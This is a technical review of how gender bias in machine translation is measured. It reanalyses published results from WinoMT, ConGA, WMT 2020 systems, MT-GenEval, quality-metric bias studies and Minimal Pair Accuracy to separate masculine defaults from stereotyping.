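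Unreadable translations also shrink the gap. If the software finds no gender in a share *u* of the translations in both halves of the test, accuracy and the gap are both multiplied by 1 − *u*. If a quarter were unreadable, the second system's measured accuracy would drop to 60 percent, the same as the first system's, and its gap would drop to 24 points.

Two systems can have similar gaps even if one follows the pronoun much more often. Manna and colleagues compared Llama 2, a general language model, with TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 that other developers trained further on translation. In Italian, Llama 2 scored 64.8 percent on stereotypical sentences and 40.1 percent on the others, a gap of 24.7 points. TowerInstruct scored 75.9 and 49.7 percent, a gap of 26.2 points. If about a tenth of the translations were unreadable, which is close to what Manna and colleagues report, the model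 above gives *c* ≈ 0.17 for Llama 2 and *c* ≈ 0.40 for TowerInstruct. By this estimate, TowerInstruct followed the pronoun more than twice as often, while *a* rose from about 0.66 to 0.74.

### Sentences without a pronoun puzzle

A wrong gender in WinoMT may only mean that the system linked the pronoun to the other person. To remove this possibility, Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, wrote a small grammar that generates sentences such as "My nurse is a good father" and "That engineer is my sister". In each sentence, a pronoun or family word, called the trigger, fixes the gender of the person with the occupation, and there is no other person it could describe. The largest version of the test has 1.8 million sentences. They used the test on four openly available models translating from English into up to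 20 languages.

They also reported unreadable translations separately from wrong ones. The best model, the larger of two versions of M2M-100, had these results:

| Target language | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Inconclusive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74 | 24 | 2 |
| German | 73 | 26 | 1 |
| Spanish | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Italian | 53 | 25 | 22 |
| Urdu | 44 | 34 | 22 |

Under the WinoMT rule, German would be ten points ahead of Spanish. But among translations whose gender could be determined, Spanish was correct 76 percent of the time and German 74 percent. Renduchintala and Williams attribute most inconclusive results to translation errors, such as *ingeniería* ("engineering") for "engineer", so these cases are often real failures unrelated to gender.

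The models made many gender errors even though the sentences leave no doubt about who is who. OPUS-MT, an older encoder-decoder model, got 41 percent right in Italian, close to the 42.6 percent that Manna and colleagues measured for it on WinoMT. The tests use different sentences and software, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result rules out confusion between two people as the general explanation. A model could still fail to connect "nurse" with "father" inside a single clause, and Renduchintala and Williams say they did not set out to find the cause of the errors.

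Accuracy was about the same whether the trigger came before or after the occupation. The researchers had expected better results when the trigger came first, as in "He works as an engineer", because the decoder would usually have translated "he" before it reached the occupation. Having the gendered pronoun already in the translation apparently did little to help the decoder choose the noun.

Translations were less accurate when the job didn't match the gender stereotype. In German, accuracy with a male trigger was 13 points lower for stereotypically female jobs than for stereotypically male ones. With a female trigger, it was 31 points lower for stereotypically male jobs than for stereotypically female ones. In Italian the drops were 12 and 23 points. Renduchintala and Williams found a larger drop for women in almost every language and model. They regard this as evidence of androcentrism,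 a "more complex type of stereotyping" that treats men as the norm.

The simple model with *c* and *a* predicts equal drops, but adding a masculine default may be enough to explain the difference. In a softmax, separate influences add up on the log-odds scale. Suppose the log-odds of a masculine noun start at 1, the trigger adds or subtracts 1, and the stereotype adds or subtracts 0.5. For men, the probability of the correct gender then falls from 92 to 82 percent when the job is stereotypically female. For women, it falls from 62 to 38 percent when the job is stereotypically male. The stereotype shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases. It changes the probability less for men because the default and the trigger both favor the masculine noun, so its probability is already high.

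Adjectives changed the models' accuracy even in these sentences, where they don't help identify who is meant. The models did better on "The nanny is my sexy sister" than on "The nanny is my logical sister". So at least some of the effect of "pretty" in the "pretty doctor" result probably comes from the word's association with women and not from easier coreference.

The other experiment replaced the occupations with invented words such as *nurson*, *plumbervist* and *farper*, which Renduchintala and Williams intended to have no stereotype. The models still did better with male triggers, as one would expect from a masculine default. But the words were not entirely neutral. Of all the invented words, *nurson* had the lowest accuracy with male triggers and the highest with female ones, presumably because it starts like "nurse".

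A German version of WinoMT makes the gender cue even clearer, because German nouns and articles often mark a person's gender. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate, DeepL, SYSTRAN and the language model GPT-4o-mini on this version. Bias persisted in most of the systems, though GPT-4o-mini did better than the five translation services.

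### Correct pronouns beside wrong nouns

Xu and Mendes checked translations by hand instead of using the alignment and gender-reading software. They translated 120 WinoMT sentences, all of which contradict a stereotype, into European Portuguese. Google Translate gave the occupation the correct gender in 67.5 percent of cases, DeepL in 58.3, ChatGPT-4o in 55 and DeepSeek-V3 in 51.7.

DeepSeek-V3 had the worst score on nouns and by far the best on pronouns. It reproduced the gender of the English pronoun in 116 of the 120 sentences, and in the other four the Portuguese did not show the gender. Since it got 58 occupations wrong, at least 54 translations must have had a correct pronoun and an incorrect noun for the same person. Xu and Mendes treat the pronoun as a sign of whether the model has identified the referent. That is too generous, since a system can translate "she" as *ela* without identifying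 the person it refers to. The result does show that the model had not simply missed the word "she", because the translation includes it.

All 120 sentences contradict a stereotype, so every wrong gender matches one. Xu and Mendes conclude that the errors systematically reinforce stereotypes, but a masculine default would also produce stereotypical errors in the 60 sentences about women. The errors about men are more informative, because a masculine default cannot turn a male nurse into a woman. DeepSeek-V3 made 75 percent of the occupations masculine. Together with its accuracy, this implies 44 errors about women and 14 about men, so its masculine default was strong. ChatGPT-4o had nearly the same accuracy, but its totals imply 25 errors about women and 29 about men, and stereotype reliance is the obvious explanation for those 29. With only 60 sentences for each gender, the exact numbers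 are not very reliable, but the two systems' error patterns are very different.

### Gender in ordinary sentences

WinoMT's sentences are artificial, and half of those in its stereotype test describe people in jobs that are unusual for their gender. *ConGA* examines ordinary English sentences and their Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART, an encoder-decoder model. A linguist marked each reference to a person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and marked every Italian word that shows a person's gender. Numbered labels connect the words for the same person. There was only one annotator, so agreement between annotators could not be measured.

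The study separates two outcomes that the word "bias" often covers. Translating a clearly female person as masculine is an error. Translating a person of unknown gender as masculine is acceptable Italian, but a large surplus of such choices still indicates a preference:

| English → Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine → masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Feminine → feminine | 104 | 88 |
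| Masculine → feminine (error) | 0 | 2 |
| Feminine → masculine (error) | 8 | 25 |
| Ambiguous → masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous → feminine | 35 | 29 |

When the English sentence specified a gender and the Italian translation showed one, TowerInstruct got it wrong in 3 percent of cases and mBART in 10 percent. All but two of the errors translated women as men. When the English was ambiguous, the models used the masculine 86 and 88 percent of the time.

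*ConGA*'s own summary scores look far worse. TowerInstruct had an F1 of 38.3 percent for masculine forms and 41.3 percent for feminine forms. Precision includes the ambiguous people in its denominator, and recall includes English pronouns that Italian normally drops. The counts show that the model gets gender right more often than wrong and treats women worse than men, though the F1 scores could suggest the opposite on both points.

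They also differ greatly from the WinoMT results. Leaving out cases where the Italian shows no gender, TowerInstruct kept 93 percent of the women in *ConGA*'s sentences feminine, and mBART kept 78 percent. On WinoMT, Manna and colleagues found 52.0 and 46.5 percent for the same two kinds of model. Part of the difference arises because WinoMT counts unreadable genders as errors. The rest is presumably because *ConGA*'s sentences have easier cues and fewer stereotypes to overcome. WinoMT is useful for provoking errors, but its scores are a poor estimate of how often those errors occur in everyday translation.

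Some of the errors in *ConGA* don't involve an occupation. In one sentence, many women had to leave their jobs once they got married, "because the husbands wouldn't let them work". Both models correctly translated "married" as the feminine *sposate*, but then used the masculine pronoun *li* for "them". A stereotype about women and marriage would have favoured the feminine, so a more plausible cause is a masculine default or a failure to link "them" to "women".

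### Scores in 2026

The 2019 scores are old, as are the chatbots that Xu and Mendes tested. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) report much higher accuracy for Tower+ 9B, a newer relative of TowerInstruct with nine billion parameters. It reached 86.9 percent in Spanish, 75.8 in French, 57.6 in Ukrainian and 51.4 in Russian. These figures exclude the sentences with "they". Excluding them in 2019 would have raised Google Translate's score for Spanish from 53.1 percent to about 57 percent.

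Tower+ 9B is a small model by 2026 standards, and a search found no gender accuracy scores for the strongest models of late 2026. Murillo and colleagues report none for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, because their Basque sentences contain no gender cue. It is therefore unclear how often the best current systems still ignore a clear "she".

The low Russian score does not by itself show poor translation or strong stereotypes. Tower+ 9B's general translation quality in Russian was high, with a COMET score of 90.9. Staliūnaitė and colleagues explain that many Russian occupations have no acceptable feminine form. *Vrach* ("doctor") is grammatically masculine, and the feminine *vrachikha* is rude, so Russian speakers use *vrach* for women as well and may show the doctor's gender only in the verb. OPUS-MT sometimes did the same with a female courier, using the masculine noun *perevozchik* with the feminine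 verb *poblagodarila* ("thanked"). A program that checks only the noun counts this as an error, although a Russian reader can tell that the courier is a woman.

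## Whether better translation systems are less biased

Gender errors that come from a general failure to understand sentences should become rarer as translation improves, but errors that come from associating mechanics with men might persist, because a better system could also learn that association better. Comparing strong and weak systems might therefore help distinguish incompetence from bias. The two are hard to measure separately, however, because a system's overall quality affects measures of its bias, and its handling of gender affects measures of its quality.

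### The WMT 2020 systems

*Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) is the largest comparison of this kind. Kocmi and colleagues ran WinoMT on the systems that research groups and companies entered in the news translation task at WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, and on four anonymous commercial services. The systems translated from English into Czech, German, Polish and Russian, giving 47 combinations of system and language.

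For Czech and Polish, they listed the possible word forms for each occupation and used grammatical software only where the lists gave no answer. The results matched native speakers' labels in 96.3 percent of a Czech sample and 98.8 percent of a Polish one, compared with an average of 87 percent in the 2019 study. In Russian, however, the software found no gender in about 13 percent of translations.

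Across the 47 combinations, systems with higher BLEU scores tended to get more genders right (correlation 0.66) and to have a smaller gap in favour of men (ΔG, −0.72), but their stereotype gap was, if anything, slightly larger (ΔS, 0.21). Kocmi and colleagues concluded that better systems make fewer errors but rely more often on stereotypes.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. With 47 data points, a correlation as strong as 0.21 would occur by chance about one time in six. The correlations also pool four languages, even though BLEU scores aren't comparable across target languages and the unreadable translations lower every system's accuracy in Russian. Some of the 0.66 correlation may therefore reflect differences between languages rather than between systems.

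Bad translation can also lower gender accuracy for reasons that have little to do with gender. In Czech, the system zlabs-nlp had the worst BLEU score (20.3, with the next worst at 25.3) and the most translations of unrecognised gender (248, against an average of 90). Most of these translations contain no word for the person, as when "hairdresser" becomes "hair salon". WinoMT counts all translations of unrecognised gender as errors, but they made up only about 7 percent of the Czech test for zlabs-nlp. Its accuracy was 34 points below that of the best Czech system, so most of the difference must come from wrong genders.

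### Little room for a stereotype gap

The same team's Polish system had the smallest stereotype gap of all 47. It was also one of the worst at gender:

| System | Target language | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlabs-nlp | Polish | 46.1 | 50.3 | 4.3 |
| SRPOL | Polish | 71.2 | 12.0 | 27.6 |
| zlabs-nlp | German | 71.9 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| eTranslation | Czech | 70.9 | 11.0 | 34.5 |
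| CUNI-Transformer | Czech | 78.0 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| CUNI-DocTransformer | Czech | 83.6 | 2.2 | 22.7 |

SRPOL's Polish system has a much higher ΔS than zlabs-nlp's, which indicates more stereotyping, but it was also more accurate on sentences that contradict stereotypes. Accuracy and ΔS together imply that SRPOL got roughly 57 percent of those sentences right, compared with roughly 44 percent for zlabs-nlp. SRPOL's ΔS is higher because its lead over zlabs-nlp was even larger on sentences that match stereotypes.

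The ΔG scores show that zlabs-nlp did much worse on women than on men. If the test has equal numbers of each, its scores mean that it got about 85 percent of the men right and 7 percent of the women, compared with about 91 and 51 percent for SRPOL. A few months earlier, Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, had warned that ΔS is misleadingly low for systems that make nearly everyone masculine. They recommended also reporting the ratio of masculine to feminine translations, because a very high or low ratio makes ΔS less relevant. WinoMT's stereotype test has 1,584 stereotypical and 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences, according to *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020), so the small ΔS is not a result of too few sentences.

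The small number of feminine nouns zlabs-nlp produced explains most of the difference between the two Polish systems, but probably not all of it. Even if zlabs-nlp had used every one of them for a stereotypically female job, its gap could not have been much more than 14 points, while SRPOL's could have reached about 55. If the stereotype effect had been as strong in zlabs-nlp as in SRPOL, measured on the log-odds scale of the previous section's illustrative model, zlabs-nlp's gap would have been about 10 points, but it was 4.3. SRPOL may therefore have relied on stereotypes more, possibly because a system has to translate "nurse" reasonably well before an association with nurses can affect the result.

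If very weak systems have no room for a gap and a perfect system has no errors, the gap should be largest somewhere in between. The Czech results fit this pattern. ΔS rises from 16.3 for the least accurate system to 34.5 for eTranslation, which is 70.9 percent accurate. Among the eight systems above 70 percent, ΔS tends to fall as accuracy rises, with a correlation of about −0.8. CUNI-DocTransformer, which was trained on whole documents instead of separate sentences, had the highest accuracy and the smallest gap of these eight. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this training helped it resolve coreference.

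The German results are similar but less clear. The correlation between accuracy and ΔS is about 0.2 across all 13 systems, but about −0.5 without one weak system, a baseline built for biomedical text. The zlabs-nlp system for German had high accuracy, almost no advantage for men and a ΔS of only 8.5 points. That low ΔS is informative because, at that accuracy, it could have been much larger.

In Polish, even a good system may have no feminine word to use. Kocmi and colleagues found 16 occupations without a feminine form in a major Polish dictionary, including driver, engineer, mechanic, scientist and surgeon. Speakers can put *pani* ("Mrs") before the masculine noun, and the scoring accepted this, but the systems got the feminine right in only 1.5 percent of translations. One translation of "The librarian waved at the mechanic and walked away from her" uses the masculine *mechanika* and then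 the feminine pronoun *niej* for the same person. Like French *soldat*, these words widen ΔS only for a system that gets the gender of most other women right, so they too can make the better system look more stereotyped.

### Changing one system at a time

Systems at a conference differ in their training data, size and design, any of which could affect both their BLEU scores and how they translate gender. Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, instead started from one model and made it faster. They limited the search to fewer candidate translations at each step, simplified the decoder's attention, removed decoder layers and stored the model's numbers with less precision. They tested the faster models on sentences like "That physician is a funny lady!", which mention only one person and make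 that person's gender clear.

Combining several of these changes cut the time needed to translate into German by 80 percent. BLEU fell from 27.2 to 24.7, a relative loss of 9 percent. Accuracy fell from 67.7 to 61.0 percent on sentences that match stereotypes, and from 39.7 to 23.3 percent on sentences that contradict them, a relative loss of 41 percent in the second case. Renduchintala and colleagues conclude that a small drop in BLEU can hide a large increase in bias.

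Relative losses make the contrast look sharper than it is, because accuracy on the second kind of sentence was low to begin with. In Spanish the fastest model lost 7.8 points on stereotypical sentences and 9.3 on the others, which is nearly the same. The clearer difference in Spanish is between men and women:

| Spanish test sentences | Original model (%) | Fastest model (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
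| Women in stereotypically female jobs | 69.4 | 58.7 | 10.7 |
| Women in stereotypically male jobs | 41.7 | 29.5 | 12.2 |
| Men in stereotypically male jobs | 88.2 | 82.3 | 5.9 |
| Men in stereotypically female jobs | 48.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 |

Women lost about twice as much as men, whatever the job. That looks like a stronger masculine default rather than heavier reliance on stereotypes. In German, however, men in stereotypically female jobs lost 15.6 points while men in stereotypically male jobs lost only 3.9, a difference that a masculine default cannot explain.

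Simplifying the decoder's attention lowered German BLEU only from 27.2 to 27.1 and slightly raised accuracy on stereotypical sentences, but it lowered accuracy on the others from 39.7 to 33.0 percent. Considering only one candidate translation at each step lowered BLEU more but hardly reduced gender accuracy. Someone choosing between the two changes by BLEU would therefore have picked the one that reduced gender accuracy more.

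Gender accuracy can also improve while BLEU stays the same. Saunders and Byrne further trained a copy of their model on 388 sentences of the form "The engineer finished her work", half with "his" and half with "her". The original model produced a translation, a program generated versions of it with the genders changed, and the retrained copy chose among them. This raised WinoMT accuracy by up to 30 percent with no loss of BLEU on ordinary text.

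Comparisons between types of model give mixed results. Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024), in *The power of Prompts*, found that general language models such as Llama 2 were worse than dedicated translation models both at translating into Catalan and Spanish and at handling gender. But when they rewrote the instructions for the chat version of Llama 2, its WinoMT accuracy rose by 12.4 points in Catalan and 11.7 in Spanish. New instructions don't change the model's embedding tables, so those tables alone had not determined its error rate. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, report that in one Spanish comparison M2M100 had higher gender accuracy than OPUS-MT, 70.8 percent against 68.0, despite a much lower COMET score.

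### The same text about a man and a woman

BLEU can measure bias as well as quality if one compares a system's scores on texts about men and texts about women that are equally hard to translate. For *MT-GenEval*, Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) took English sentences from Wikipedia about people of one gender and had annotators write a second version of each with the gender changed. For example, "Her family moved to the midwest where she was educated" became "His family moved to the midwest where he was educated". Professional translators then wrote reference translations of both versions in eight languages, making the two differ only where gender required it.

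Three commercial systems scored 9.6 BLEU points higher on average on the masculine versions. The gaps ranged from 6.0 to 15.3 points in seven of the languages and were close to zero in Arabic.

Much of this gap may come from counting the same gender errors a second time. BLEU compares sequences of up to four words, so one wrong word breaks several matches. In a 25-word translation that otherwise agrees with the reference, one wrong word in the middle lowers BLEU from 100 to about 89. The Italian references in a sample of these sentences averaged 4.6 gendered words each. A few masculine forms in texts about women could therefore produce a gap of this size even if the systems translated everything else equally well.

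Currey and colleagues also looked for differences in the rest of the sentence. A native German speaker read the translations with the largest score gaps between the masculine and feminine versions and found that most differed in quality in parts unrelated to gender. The difference was much larger when the masculine version was better than when the feminine version was better. One of their own models translated "I wanted my father back" as *ich meinen Vater wollte* ("I wanted my father"), but translated "I wanted my mother back" as *ich meine Mutter pflegte* ("I took care of my mother"). Both translations have the correct gender, so a test like WinoMT would count both as correct. This was a small check by one person, on sentences chosen because their scores differed most, so it shows that such differences exist but not how common they are.

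*MT-GenEval* also contains sentences whose only gender cue is in an earlier sentence. A system that translates each sentence separately cannot use that cue, even if its BLEU scores are excellent. Human judges found that the commercial systems got 50.5 to 61.3 percent of these sentences right, little better than guessing. When Currey and colleagues trained their own models on text that included the preceding sentences, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 73.6 percent in German and by about 3 points in French and Russian.

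### Why controlling for quality can be circular

Comparing systems, or texts about men and women, at equal levels of quality can hide gender bias, because the quality score already includes the gender errors. Suppose a system translates texts about men and women identically, except that it gives many of the women masculine nouns. Its BLEU score is lower for the texts about women for that reason alone. Controlling for BLEU would remove the gender gap and suggest that the system is merely worse at translating these texts, although every extra error is a gender error.

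Comparing systems with the same BLEU score has a similar flaw. The system with more gender errors must be better at something else to reach the same score, so the comparison does not isolate gender.

Automatic scores that don't need a reference translation can also be biased. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 of these quality estimation metrics on pairs of human translations that differ only in gender. When the English didn't specify gender, most metrics scored the masculine version higher. When a word in the English sentence made the gender clear, the metrics sometimes scored the wrong version higher, and ten of the 11 did so more often when the person was a woman. One metric, xCOMET XL, made 1.8 times as many errors for women as for men.

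The differences in score are small, but a cut-off can produce a large difference between the shares of masculine and feminine translations kept. Developers often use quality estimation to remove bad translations from training data. With one metric, CometKiwi 23 XXL, a threshold of 0.8 would keep 75 percent of the masculine Italian translations and 63 percent of the feminine ones, even though both versions are equally correct. A researcher who used that score to select good translations would discard a larger share of the feminine ones before measuring anything.

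Quality metrics can have a problem similar to that of zlabs-nlp. The language model Mistral 7B rated feminine and masculine versions of translations almost equally on average, but this was because its scores barely depended on gender. In 74 percent of the sentences with a clear gender cue, it did not score the correct version higher, mostly because it gave both versions the same score.

Zaranis and colleagues show one way to control for quality without this circularity. They translated the masculine and feminine versions of *MT-GenEval* sentences with Google Translate and kept only pairs in which both translations had the correct gender and similar BLEU scores. About half the pairs remained. None of these translations contained a gender error, so gender errors could not have lowered their BLEU scores. The seven metrics they tested this way still made 1.2 to 2 times as many errors for women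 as for men. The method works for studying metrics but not translation systems, because it removes the errors that a study of those systems would need to count.

### Stereotypes in the scores

The metrics' preferences also vary with the occupation. In *GAMBIT+*, Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) built a test from English, Turkish and Finnish texts that mention an occupation without revealing the person's gender. Each text has a masculine and a feminine translation in each of 11 languages, giving 33 language pairs. Each of the ten metrics they analysed gave the two versions significantly different scores in every language pair it covered.

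The ten occupations for which masculine translations had the largest scoring advantage included ships' engineers and plumbers, with an average difference of 15.4 to 18.0 percent of a metric's range. For the ten at the other end, which included midwives and childcare workers, feminine translations scored higher by only 0.8 to 7.2 percent. The order of the occupations suggests stereotyping, and the larger advantage for masculine translations suggests a general bias toward masculine forms. Translations themselves show both patterns.

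Unusual wording may explain some of that preference. In the Russian example that Filandrianos and colleagues print, the feminine version keeps the masculine noun for "professor" and changes only the verb. A metric could wrongly penalize this as a grammatical error, and Russian was among the three languages with the largest differences. A language model wrote the translations, and a second model checked a tenth of them and judged that gender was the only difference in 87 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the language.

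A metric can judge translations well and still be gender-biased. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics with human ratings of English–German translations. GEMBA-MQM, which asks a language model to list translation errors, agreed best with the humans, at 0.830. It also had the strongest bias toward masculine translations into German, scoring feminine versions 2.5 percent lower on average.

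Jang and colleagues' own method rewrites each translation in the other gender and scores both versions with an ordinary metric. The more the two scores differ, the more weight it gives to a further score from a language model instructed to check for gender bias. For example, if the scores differ by 0.02 and the source doesn't specify a gender, the language model's score gets a weight of about 9 percent. Applying the method to the metric CometKiwi 22 raised the average ratio of feminine to masculine scores across six languages from 0.985 to 0.994, where 1 would be equal treatment. Agreement with human ratings rose from 0.743 to 0.812, though part of that gain presumably comes from adding a language model's judgement, regardless of its effect on gender bias.

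### The work of correcting translations

Another approach is to measure how much work it takes to correct a translation, rather than use automatic scores. In *What the Harm?*, 88 people corrected Google Translate's Italian, Spanish or German translations of English texts. Most were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students. Each sample had 250 sentences. For each sentence, one participant corrected the translation to refer to a woman, and another corrected it to refer to a man.

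On average, participants took 2 hours 27 minutes to edit the feminine versions of a sample and 1 hour 8 minutes to edit the masculine versions. They changed the equivalent of 12.7 percent of the words in the feminine versions and 4.0 percent in the masculine ones. The time difference was smallest for Italian sentences with a gender cue, where the feminine versions took 2 hours 58 minutes and the masculine versions 2 hours 11 minutes. It was largest for German sentences without a gender cue, where the feminine versions took more than four times as long.

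These figures measure unequal quality of service but don't show its cause. Where the English gave no gender, a masculine translation was often acceptable, but a woman still had more to correct. The extra work is a harm whether it comes from a grammatical convention, a rare feminine noun or a stereotype, so the study is strong evidence of harm but weak evidence about embeddings. Every sentence in the study needed at least one gendered word, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary texts, where such words are less frequent.

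Automatic scores were poor predictors of the difference in editing between the feminine and masculine versions. For individual sentences, that difference had a correlation of only −0.19 with the difference in BLEU, and COMET predicted it even less well. Because everyone corrected output from Google Translate, the study cannot show whether a system with better scores would have reduced the inequality.

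The researchers also estimated who would pay for the extra work in Italian. Under a common pricing scheme based on the amount of editing, correcting 5,629 words would cost €202.63 for the feminine versions and €177.30 for the masculine ones. The customer would pay 14 percent more for the feminine versions, although the professionals had spent 78 percent more time on them. If the translator charges by the word, both versions cost €177.30 and the extra work is unpaid.

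## Paired and neutral test sentences

When a system uses a masculine noun for a mechanic referred to as "she", that translation alone doesn't show whether the pronoun affected the noun. To find out, researchers change "she" to "he" or "they" and translate the sentence again. Nothing else in the sentence changes, so if the noun changes gender, the pronoun must have caused it. A simpler check uses only one translation and tests whether the noun agrees in gender with the pronoun that refers to it.

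### Agreement between noun and pronoun

*Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues, 2023) uses this simpler check, which it calls target-side consistency. The score is the share of translations in which a noun and its pronoun have the same grammatical gender, whether or not that gender is right. If a system translates both "doctor" and "her" as masculine when the doctor is a woman, the translation still counts as consistent.

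The score also works for objects. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The French word for suitcase is feminine (*la valise*) and the word for trophy is masculine, so *elle* links the pronoun to the suitcase and *il* links it to the trophy. Stereotypes about men and women have no bearing on this choice.

Yehudai and colleagues compared six translation systems with three English coreference resolvers, programs trained specifically to link pronouns to nouns. On WinoMT, the resolvers picked the right person in 76.6 to 83.7 percent of sentences. The translation systems' consistency ranged from 49.8 percent (OPUS-MT into Russian) to 78.0 percent (Microsoft into German). On the sentences about objects, the best resolver reached only 60.8 percent, and the best translation system, mBART50, averaged 46.2 percent over German, French and Russian.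 Native speakers checked 750 cases and found that the scoring software was right more than 90 percent of the time on average.

Yehudai and colleagues treat consistency as an upper bound on a system's coreference ability, because a noun and pronoun can agree by luck. But consistency can also underestimate that ability, since a system can link "she" to the mechanic and still write *il meccanico* because the feminine noun is rare. An English resolver never has to produce a feminine noun, so part of its lead over translation systems may have nothing to do with coreference. In the sentences about objects, many failures were neutral pronouns. OPUS-MT used *cela* or *c'* ("that") in 31 percent of its French translations, which avoids choosing between the two nouns rather than choosing the wrong one.

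When a noun refers to a person, the consistency score adds little information beyond gender accuracy. On WinoMT, OPUS-MT's two scores differ by less than seven points in each of the six languages. A small gap is expected if the system usually gets the pronoun right, because a noun that agrees with a correct pronoun also has the correct gender.

Yehudai and colleagues also point out that bias and coreference ability are separate, since a system that assigned gender at random would be unbiased but very poor at coreference. On WinoMT, it would have a ΔG and ΔS of about zero while getting the gender of half the people wrong. A low bias score can therefore mean that a system is equally inaccurate for all groups.

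Their attempt to improve OPUS-MT is better evidence about causes. They trained it further on sentences in which a gendered pronoun refers to a noun, and its consistency on WinoMT rose by 4.6 to 11.8 points, depending on the language. In another version, they put tags around the noun and its pronoun so that the system did not have to link them itself. With correct tags, consistency rose by a further 5.6 points in German and 1.8 in Hebrew, hardly changed in Spanish and French, and fell by 2.0 in Russian and 4.0 in Arabic. If failed coreference were the main cause of the remaining errors, the tags should have helped much more. However, the system may not have learned to use them, as it had only 19,000 training sentences of this kind for Russian and 38,000 for German.

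### Minimal Pair Accuracy

In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), Manna, Alishahi and colleagues proposed Minimal Pair Accuracy (MPA), the share of "he"/"she" sentence pairs in which both translations have the correct gender. One pair is "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". It counts as accurate only if the Italian has *la bibliotecaria* for the "she" sentence and *il bibliotecario* for the "he" sentence. A system that always used the masculine, or always followed the stereotype that librarians are women, would use the same noun in both translations and get the pair wrong.

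The pairs come from WinoMT's stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets, which differ only in the pronouns. Manna and colleagues tested three encoder-decoder models in 2025. In their 2026 study, they added three decoder-only models with seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on single-language and paired texts, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow translation instructions.

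Because the two sets are matched, the published scores also reveal how many pairs had one correct translation and how many had none. If *A* and *B* are the accuracies on the two sets and *M* is the MPA, then

$$\text{one correct} = A + B - 2M, \qquad \text{neither correct} = 1 - A - B + M$$

The last two columns of this table follow from these formulas:

| Model | Gender accuracy (%) | Both correct: MPA (%) | One correct (%) | Neither correct (%) |
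|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 6.1 | 77.7 | 16.2 |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 30.2 | 61.7 | 8.0 |
| mBART | 60.9 | 38.5 | 53.7 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 13.1 | 78.7 | 8.2 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 12.3 | 77.2 | 10.5 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 11.1 |

When exactly one translation in a pair is correct, the noun has the same gender in both, unless the software could not read the other translation. So for Llama 2, replacing "he" with "she" did not change the noun's gender in up to four fifths of the pairs. This cannot be inferred from its accuracy of 48.9 percent, because a noun whose gender never changes is correct half the time.

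If the software can read a gender in both translations of a pair, both can be wrong only if the genders are reversed, with a feminine noun for "he" and a masculine one for "she". That would be strange, so unreadable translations are a more likely explanation for pairs with neither correct. On the full WinoMT set, the software found no gender in 9.4 percent of Llama 2's translations, 10.3 percent of TowerBase's and 12.8 percent of TowerInstruct's, which is close to their shares of pairs with neither correct (8.2, 10.5 and 11.1 percent). Even if both translations in all of those pairs were actually correct, Llama 2's MPA would be only 21 percent and TowerInstruct's 48.

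A translator that chose every gender at random would get both sentences right in 25 percent of pairs, an MPA about twice Llama 2's, without using the pronoun. Llama 2 scores lower than chance because it usually gives the noun the same gender in both sentences. Random choice would also reverse the genders in another 25 percent of pairs. TowerInstruct got 36.7 percent of pairs right and reversed at most 11.1 percent, so the pronoun clearly influenced many of its nouns.

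### Which gender the pronoun fails to change

The published scores can also be used to calculate results separately for stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. In the next table, "only 'he' correct" mostly means that the noun was masculine in both translations, and "only 'she' correct" that it was feminine in both.

| Model and type of job | Both correct (%) | Only "he" correct (%) | Only "she" correct (%) | Neither correct (%) |
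|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, male jobs | 7 | 83 | 3 | 7 |
| Llama 2, female jobs | 19 | 51 | 20 | 10 |
| TowerInstruct, male jobs | 36 | 50 | 4 | 9 |
| TowerInstruct, female jobs | 37 | 21 | 28 | 13 |

Llama 2 relies on stereotypes to some extent, because it used the feminine both times for about 20 percent of the female jobs and only 3 percent of the male ones. But even for female jobs, it used the masculine both times more than twice as often as the feminine. The three encoder-decoder models also leaned towards the masculine for female jobs. By this calculation, the masculine default accounts for more of the failures than stereotypes do, whereas Manna and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models mostly ignore gender cues in favour of stereotypes.

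TowerInstruct is the exception. With female jobs, it used the feminine both times in 28 percent of cases and the masculine both times in 21 percent. A weaker masculine default seems to have made its stereotypes more visible. The weaker default would also explain why, compared with TowerBase, its accuracy rose from 22.6 to 52.0 percent for women but fell from 78.4 to 72.9 percent for men.

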